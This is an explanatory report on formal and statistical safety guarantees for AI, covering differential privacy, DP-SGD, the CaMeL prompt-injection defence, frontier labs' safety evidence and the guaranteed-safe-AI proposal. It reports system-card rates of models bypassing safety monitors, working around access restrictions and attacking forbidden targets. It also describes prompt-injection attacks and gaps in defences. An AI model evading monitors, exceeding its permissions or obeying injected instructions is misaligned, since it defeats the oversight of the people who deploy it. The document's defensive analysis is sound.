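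Other critics thought the guarantee was too weak. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) recounts how the Bureau started with an ε of 4.2 and raised it repeatedly after data users reacted badly to its test data. The Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for the data used to draw voting districts. Since e^19.61 is about 325 million, this ε alone rules out almost nothing.

The guarantee is stronger than it appears from the ε of 19.61. The Bureau tracked privacy loss with a measure suited to bell-curve noise, then converted it to a single ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which discarded much of the information. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses the original measure to analyze an attacker who tries to tell which of two datasets, differing in one person's record, produced the published tables. If the attacker accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the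 guarantee is as strong as an ε of 4.25. At rates of 5% and 10%, the equivalent ε is 2.94 and 3.18, respectively.

With an ε of 4.25 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker can detect the record at most e^4.25 × 1%, or about 70%, of the time. The published ε and δ would allow nearly 100%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit from the original measure is about 95%, so the guarantee restricts an attacker who avoids false alarms much more than one who tolerates them.

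### The 2026 ban on adding noise

In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from new Census Bureau statistics. The preferred alternative is coarsening, or publishing less detail, and the Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns about accuracy and trust. The ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau can't return to its previous heuristic.

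Coarsening can fail when several totals overlap. Dwork, in *An American privacy emergency*, a 2026 blog post signed by Abowd and five other researchers, imagines a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency hides each company's size by publishing only combined figures. With made-up numbers, they might be:

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both companies in North Bend | 15 |
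| Both companies in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 30 |
| Both publicly owned companies (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 18 |

The last two totals together count North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting South Bend's total leaves 30 + 18 − 28 = 20, so North Bend's brewery has 10 employees. The other three companies must then have 5, 20 and 8. Adding random noise to the totals would prevent anyone from working out these exact numbers.

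Cynthia Dwork helped invent differential privacy and Abowd worked on the 2020 system, so both have a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check the algebra. Dwork and Abowd attribute the order to politics, citing an organization founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, which objected that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status.

In August 2026 the Bureau indefinitely postponed new estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the ban. The Bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Abowd, Adams and colleagues had found that the available alternatives to TopDown would either fail to protect confidentiality or make the data too inaccurate for drawing voting districts.

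### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Training a neural network privately is harder than publishing private counts, because each record can affect every weight many times. The standard method, DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, limits that effect at every training step:

1. Draw a random batch, giving each training example the same small chance of selection.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example. The gradient is the list of changes to the weights that the example calls for.
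3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each value, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Update the weights and add the step's privacy loss to a running total.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and an unusual example has a gradient of length 4. The program divides the gradient by 4, so the example can change the sum by at most 1, and the added noise hides much of that change. The total privacy loss depends on the noise level σ, the chance of selecting each example and the number of steps. The proof holds regardless of the network's design or what it learns.

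Large batches make the noise tolerable. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, used σ = 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. After averaging over the batch, the noise vector across all parameters has a length of roughly 0.04C. With batches of 5,000 and the same σ, its length would be about 3.9C, longer than any clipped gradient.

### VaultGemma

Developers often apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model on private data. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it to adapt a code-completion model. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, not personal information the model may have memorized during its original training.

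In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model with differential privacy from the start. It was the largest open model trained that way at the time. They guarantee ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a given sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure.

This guarantee applies to each training sequence separately, so it is weaker for a person or secret that appears in several. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. If a phone number appears in two sequences, the combined limit is ε = 4, which means that someone who starts with even odds on whether those sequences were in the training data could become at most 98% certain. With seven sequences, ε is 14 and the limit rises above 99.9999%.

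Privacy also made the model less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of similar size, and with GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Some of the gap between the two Gemma models comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods, which VaultGemma didn't use. The largest drop is on trivia, probably because a rare fact may appear in only a few training examples, and private training limits how much the model can learn from each.

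In September 2026, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tested the private model VaultGemma, measuring what share of the claims in its answers were factually supported. On AI topics, the average was 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 and 11 points below Gemma 3. Making a model private may therefore make it less truthful.

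To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues prompted models with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether the models produced the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or close copies, but every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. By the zero-failure formula for red-teaming, finding no copies in a million passages gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 in a million on the copying rate. That limit applies only to similar passages and this way of prompting, whereas the differential privacy guarantee covers every attack.

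### Deduplication and output filters

Most developers use heuristics against memorization instead. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data, because models are much more likely to memorize text they see many times. Output filters block answers that match the training data. Neither method needs noise, so a model can keep nearly all its ability.

These heuristics can work well. Sinha and colleagues report that memorization fell from one generation of Gemma to the next as training methods changed, though those methods carried no privacy guarantee. But a model can still memorize a passage that appears only once if the passage is unusual. In 2023 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues also showed that even a filter that blocks every exact copy can give a false sense of privacy, because a model can reproduce the same text with small changes.

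Deduplication also makes a differential privacy guarantee more useful. If a secret appears in one sequence instead of seven, VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to it in full. An output filter adds less protection because it may stop some leaks through a company's own service, but not from a model whose weights are public.

### Privacy audits and the meaning of a large ε

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack can give a lower limit, much as attacks and verifiers enclose a classifier's true robust accuracy from two sides. In a privacy audit, the auditor tries to tell whether a model's training data included a particular record. For any such attack,

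detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

so ε must be at least ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 small models with a test record and 1,000 without it. The attack flags the record as present in 200 of the models trained with it and 10 of those trained without it. The estimated lower limit is ln(20% / 1%), or about 3.0. Allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least about 2.3. If the proof gives ε ≤ 8, the true value is probably between 2.3 and 8. Training a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so auditors of these models put many test records into one training run and use more cautious statistics.

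An audit can also reveal that the guarantee is false. If the developer of those small models had claimed ε = 1, the result would show an error in the proof or the program. In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues audited a published program for private training and found that it didn't provide the guarantee its developers claimed.

Models with a large ε often resist attacks much better than the guarantee requires. One reason is that the guarantee must hold even against an attacker who knows every record except the one in question. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) argues that real attackers' uncertainty about the rest of the data gives the record extra protection. The proof for DP-SGD also allows the attacker to see the model after every training step, while most real attackers see only the finished model.

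Privacy risk also depends on the attacker's goal. Detecting whether a record was in the data requires one bit of information, but reconstructing the record requires getting many details right at once. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic data, found that as ε increased, reconstruction stopped improving at fairly low values, while earlier research on two of the same methods had found that detection kept improving up to an ε of 1,000. It concludes that this limit on reconstruction is an experimental finding, not a guarantee.

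A developer who trains a model with differential privacy at ε = 8 gets a weak guarantee and perhaps a good heuristic defense. The guarantee still has some value if the attacker starts with little information. An attacker who initially sees a one-in-a-million chance that a record was in the training data can become at most 0.3% confident that it was. If the attacker already strongly suspects that the record was there, the developer has to rely on audits, and a later attack may do better than the ones used in those audits.

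### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading untrusted data

Prompt injection hides instructions in email, web pages or other text that an AI agent reads. *AgentSys* (2026) distinguishes two results. The injected text may make the agent take actions that nobody asked for, or it may corrupt the data the agent uses in a legitimate action.

Databases once had a similar problem because programs pasted users' input directly into commands. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers solved it by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the input, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input. A language model can't reliably separate instructions from data internally because it reads both as one stream of text.

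CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates them outside the model:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. If a step requires information from an untrusted document, a second model extracts it, but that model can't use any tools.
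3. The code labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the data inherits the labels.
4. Before each action, the code checks the labels against security rules. If the action breaks a rule, the code blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose a user writes, "Send the budget to the address in Dana's note." The program reads the note, extracts an address, opens the budget and sends it. If an attacker has added "delete all files" to the note, that instruction has no effect because the program has no step that deletes files. If the attacker has instead replaced Dana's address with their own, the second model may extract the wrong address. But the code then blocks the email, however persuasive the attacker's wording is, because the budget's label doesn't list that address as a permitted reader.

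Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injected instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

### Attacks that CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions an agent takes and where data can go, but several kinds of attack remain possible:

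- **False information.** An attacker can put a wrong date or a misleading claim in a document. If the user only wants a summary, the agent may repeat it without breaking any rule.
- **Side channels.** Suppose a program opens a web page only if a private message contains a certain word. The page's owner can learn about the message from the visit, even though the program never sends the message to anyone. CaMeL's developers demonstrated attacks of this kind themselves.
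- **Wrong labels.** CaMeL trusts the user's request. If someone tricks the user into pasting malicious text into it, the planning model will read that text as an instruction.
- **Weak rules.** A rule that lets the agent email any colleague also lets an attacker cause an unwanted email to a colleague.

The programming language also makes strong proofs harder. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as error handling still make the flow of information difficult to analyze. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on how many times a loop can repeat.

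### Related designs and their use

Several other systems check an agent's actions with ordinary code. FIDES labels data by both secrecy and trustworthiness. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, and developers can add it to existing agents without rewriting them. Its developers reported that it reduced the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But a language model writes Progent's rules, so there is no guarantee that they are the right ones, even though code enforces them exactly.

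Researchers are still extending the approach. *ROPE* (2026) enforces rules based on where instructions come from, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) aims to prevent agents from leaking private data, and *Flowsh* (November 2026) applies information-flow control to the command line, which coding agents use heavily. Most of the published evidence comes from prototypes and benchmarks, though Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version of FIDES. They warn that this version treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

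### Comparison with trained detectors

The usual alternatives are to train a model to ignore injected instructions or to add a classifier that detects them, like the guardrails that screen for harmful requests. These are easier to add and don't restrict the agent to a fixed plan. But according to Narisetty and colleagues, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses of this kind, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

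A trained defense is also more likely to fail when an attacker can try repeatedly. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, prompt injections succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after a hundred would have been 99%, so some cases were much harder to attack than others. A developer facing a persistent attacker still can't rely on the 4.7% figure.

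Designs like CaMeL have faced fewer adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and found that it reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this as a single small test because they used one hand-written attack template and did not search automatically for better wording.

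Such tests matter less for the part of a design that has a guarantee. If the plan has no step that deletes files and the code runs only the plan, new wording can't add such a step. Testers can learn more by looking for errors in the code, gaps in the rules and side channels, because the guarantee doesn't exclude those.

### Why the proofs don't depend on the network

Differential privacy and CaMeL both have exact specifications because they rely on properties a computer can track rather than on the meaning of a text. Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change the probabilities of different outcomes, while CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and controls which actions may use it.

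The proofs also don't depend on how the network behaves. Clipping limits every gradient regardless of the network's size or design, and CaMeL's code checks every action regardless of which model wrote the plan. A developer can therefore switch to a larger model without a new proof, whereas bound propagation would require one.

The guarantee still depends on correct code. An error in clipping or in a label can invalidate it, just as errors in certifiers have produced false certificates. But this code is much smaller than a language model, so engineers can review it line by line or verify it with existing tools. This is far more practical than proving properties of a whole AI system.

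These guarantees work only when the danger comes from a particular record or an untrusted source. If a user asks a model for help with a weapon, neither guarantee would prevent the model from answering, because CaMeL trusts the user and the answer may draw on thousands of public documents, none of which matters much by itself.

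## What developers and regulators accept as evidence

Some guarantees work with a network of any size, but the companies that train the largest models rely mainly on test results and expert judgment to decide whether to release one. They publish some of this evidence in system cards, which accompany new models, and explain in safety frameworks how they make these decisions. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines eight such documents from four companies, points out that a company may never share the evidence that matters most to its decision.

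### OpenAI compares each model with the last

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly reports failure rates and compares them with those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows some of these rates. The first three tests did not include the safeguards that OpenAI adds in normal use.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety monitor that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
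| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed an injected instruction at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The improvements are large, but OpenAI doesn't say how high a rate on these tests would have led it to hold the model back. It gives 95% confidence intervals for separate tests of how often the model refuses known jailbreaks. Half of those jailbreak prompts were generated by an attack program that OpenAI hadn't used for training, so the results are some evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

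The choice of measure also affects how secure a model appears. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside content. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The 8.5% in the table comes from a different set of 1,810 attacks, assembled by the testing company Gray Swan. A buyer who saw only the 99.79% figure would probably underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

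Six days after the release, OpenAI added warnings about how to interpret the zero results. The hacking test used only two planted targets, and OpenAI cautions that seeing no attacks on them doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. By the zero-failure formula, even a thousand independent runs without an attack would leave a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the attack rate.

### Anthropic relies on expert ratings and graded words

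For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, assesses whether the model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Specialists worked through scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert).

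Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The median score from the biology experts was 2, and nobody gave a 4. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, five teams of biologists used the model. The graders couldn't reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model was below the threshold, because it produced few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

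The three chemists disagree too widely for a confidence interval to be of much use. The threshold is also poorly suited to proof, since nobody has a mathematical definition of replacing scarce expertise. Anthropic couldn't say with full confidence whether the model had crossed a lower threshold, which concerns help with known weapons. It applied the safeguards anyway, a reasonable precaution that doesn't require an exact measurement.

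Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models might act against its intentions with catastrophic results. It divides this risk into factors and grades each in words. For example, it rates severe, unnoticed misalignment that broadly affects a model's behavior as "very unlikely", and Anthropic as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

Two readers could agree with every sentence of the argument and still reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 20, because "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" don't specify probabilities. If one reader takes them to mean 5% and 60%, the chance of unprevented harm is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 2%. If another takes them to mean 0.5% and 80%, it is 0.005 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1%.

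*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the overall risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the rating to "low", a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents. A developer should revise its judgment when models misbehave. But because the earlier rating had no number, nobody can tell whether it was wrong or the risk had grown.

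Outsiders also have limited means of checking such an argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report to work from and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. With a computer-checked proof, a reviewer could rerun the checker instead of relying on the developer's account.

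### Google asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without further protection could contribute to severe harm. If a model reaches one, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

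A safety case can include a proof, but Google doesn't require one. The evidence may come from automated tests, red-teaming, the scale of the release and past incidents. Google also considers which other models are publicly available. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk. Google could therefore accept safeguards it would have rejected a month earlier, even if they fail just as often.

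Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain", because there is little historical or experimental data. A proven limit on a guardrail's miss rate wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because the expected harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how much damage a successful attempt would cause.

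### What the laws require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. They must also take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data, where appropriate. Article 9 comes closer to a quantified standard by requiring testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". But the developer chooses the thresholds and can use ordinary tests to show that a system meets them.

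Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming), but the Act sets no maximum failure rate for those tests.

American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. It defines catastrophic risk partly as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be.

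New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can enforce a numerical limit only if that framework includes one.

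None of these laws requires a proved bound or prevents a developer from offering one. Article 15's accuracy statement would be a natural place for a certified figure.

### Aviation regulators ask for more

The *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA expects applicants to provide quantifiable generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to develop it.

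A simple bound of this kind shows how hard that is. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on n training cases by at most

√((ln H + ln 20) / 2n)

where H is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A collision-avoidance network in the ACAS Xu family has about 13,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, H is 2^416,000 and ln H is about 288,000. Even with a million training cases, the bound is 0.38, so a network with no training errors could be wrong on 38% of new cases.

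When the finished network is tested on a million fresh cases, H is 1 and the bound falls to about 0.12 percentage points. This much tighter bound is useful, but it covers only the average case and is still far from one failure in a billion.

EASA has also explored exact proofs. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), its study with Collins Aerospace, examines formal verification of a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. The 2026 competition showed that verifiers do well on such networks. A regulator can reasonably ask for this kind of evidence when the task permits it, but chatbot developers currently have no good way to provide it.

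### Why developers prefer heuristics

In many ordinary companies, the choice between a heuristic and a guarantee rarely comes up. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. Jaron Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*. These practitioners got little motivation or training from their employers, couldn't judge the risk of an attack, and had other goals that took priority.

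Kathrin Grosse and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that researchers often assume attackers have information that real attackers rarely get. If attackers can't see a model's weights, the company may reasonably doubt that it needs a proof against attackers who can. The survey mostly concerns conventional machine learning, and the leading AI companies have far larger security teams.

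The extra computation required is a weaker explanation for those companies. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, and accepts a "significant compute cost" for a safeguard with no guarantee. Computing needs rule out the most demanding methods, such as those that take 100,000 runs for each answer, but not methods that need only modestly more computation.

Developers also accept some loss of usefulness. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests in order to leave a wider safety margin. But developers are unlikely to accept a loss as large as certified training causes, or a guardrail that refuses a fifth of harmless cases.

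Frequent updates are an obstacle to proofs about a particular network. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 69 days later. Any proof about the old weights would not have applied to the new model. A judgment is easier to carry over from one model to the next, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the new alignment assessment as a "delta" from the last one. But updates don't explain the absence of statistical bounds, which need only a new test after each update, or of protections like CaMeL, whose proofs don't depend on the weights.

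Missing specifications are a bigger obstacle to safety proofs. OpenAI counts a response as safe if its policies don't disallow it. It warns that scores from different system cards may not be comparable because policies, graders and datasets change. A proof that a model follows last year's policy could still be valid after the company has changed what it wants from the model.

Even so, a developer can publish the number of tests and failures without a perfect specification, but Kaur's review of nine disclosures found only one result with both numbers. Lack of demand better explains this gap. No law requires these numbers, and the frameworks are partly voluntary. Anthropic calls its own a "voluntary framework" and put three new versions into effect between late April and early July 2026.

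### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful systems to provide a proof that harm is unlikely, or at least a quantified bound on its probability. A verifier would check a system's planned actions against a specification of acceptable outcomes, using a mathematical model of how the world responds.

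Consider an AI system that controls a power grid. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The world model would describe generators, demand and the chance of equipment failures. The verifier would then have to establish

P(frequency stays within limits | world model, planned actions) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε, such as one in a million per day. If it couldn't, a simpler controller would take over. The system that proposes the actions can be a large network that nobody understands, because the proof concerns its proposals.

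The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model treats failures at two power stations as independent when both depend on the same gas pipeline, the stated risk could be far too low even though every step of the proof is right. The same error can occur when separately written versions of a program are assumed to fail independently.

Andrew Dickson's central criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs concern symbols, while a model of the physical world is always an approximation. He argues that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model well. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, for example, a verifier would need a reliable model of the human body. It would also need accurate data about the current state of whatever it is modeling. Dickson doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles soon.

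In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia, who also co-wrote the proposal, had already listed modeling the environment and writing specifications among the main challenges. Supporters of the approach respond that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It can allow a range of possible failure rates and include the chance that two stations fail together, and the system can switch to the backup when measurements stop matching the model's predictions.

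This answer works well for a power grid, where engineers know the physics and already use such models. It works less well for an assistant that talks to millions of people. A cautious model of how people might use a chemistry explanation would have to allow so many outcomes that the verifier would reject almost every answer. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a general guarantee of safety but weaker against guarantees for particular machines.

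The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to testing the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. It aimed to build tools for writing world models and specifications, and to try them in areas such as energy, where success would be measurable. The release decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described above don't rely on a guarantee of this kind.

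### Proofs became cheap in 2026

One of the main objections to formal proof used to be the labor it required. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) spent roughly 20 person-years, including tool development, verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, which had about 8,700 lines of C code. Few companies could justify that much work for software they planned to change within months.

AI agents have made formalizing large proofs much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a time of 30 hours for formalizing the proof. Both times are far shorter than the years of expert work such a project once required,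 though they don't measure cost, since more agents can work at once.

Axiom Math, an AI company, used dozens of agents to check the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Nobody has to trust the agents in such a project, because a small program checks every step.

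Agents could also make several AI safety guarantees more dependable by verifying the code that calculates certified radii, adds noise during private training or enforces an agent's security rules. Such code suits verification because its correct behavior is fairly easy to state.

Using more agents helps much less with proofs about the models themselves. If a network has an adversarial example within the chosen radius, no number of agents can prove that it doesn't. Even when a property is true, the proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Mathematicians can often use a general argument instead of checking each case, but the weights of a trained network may have no structure that allows one.

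Somebody also has to choose the formal statement to be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and a reader can compare the formal version with that sentence in minutes. The classification of finite simple groups takes more care to check because its statement depends on definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proof could be valid but establish a different theorem from the one intended.

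For a language model, people would still have to decide which answers count as harmful help and how unlikely such an answer must be before a company may release the model.
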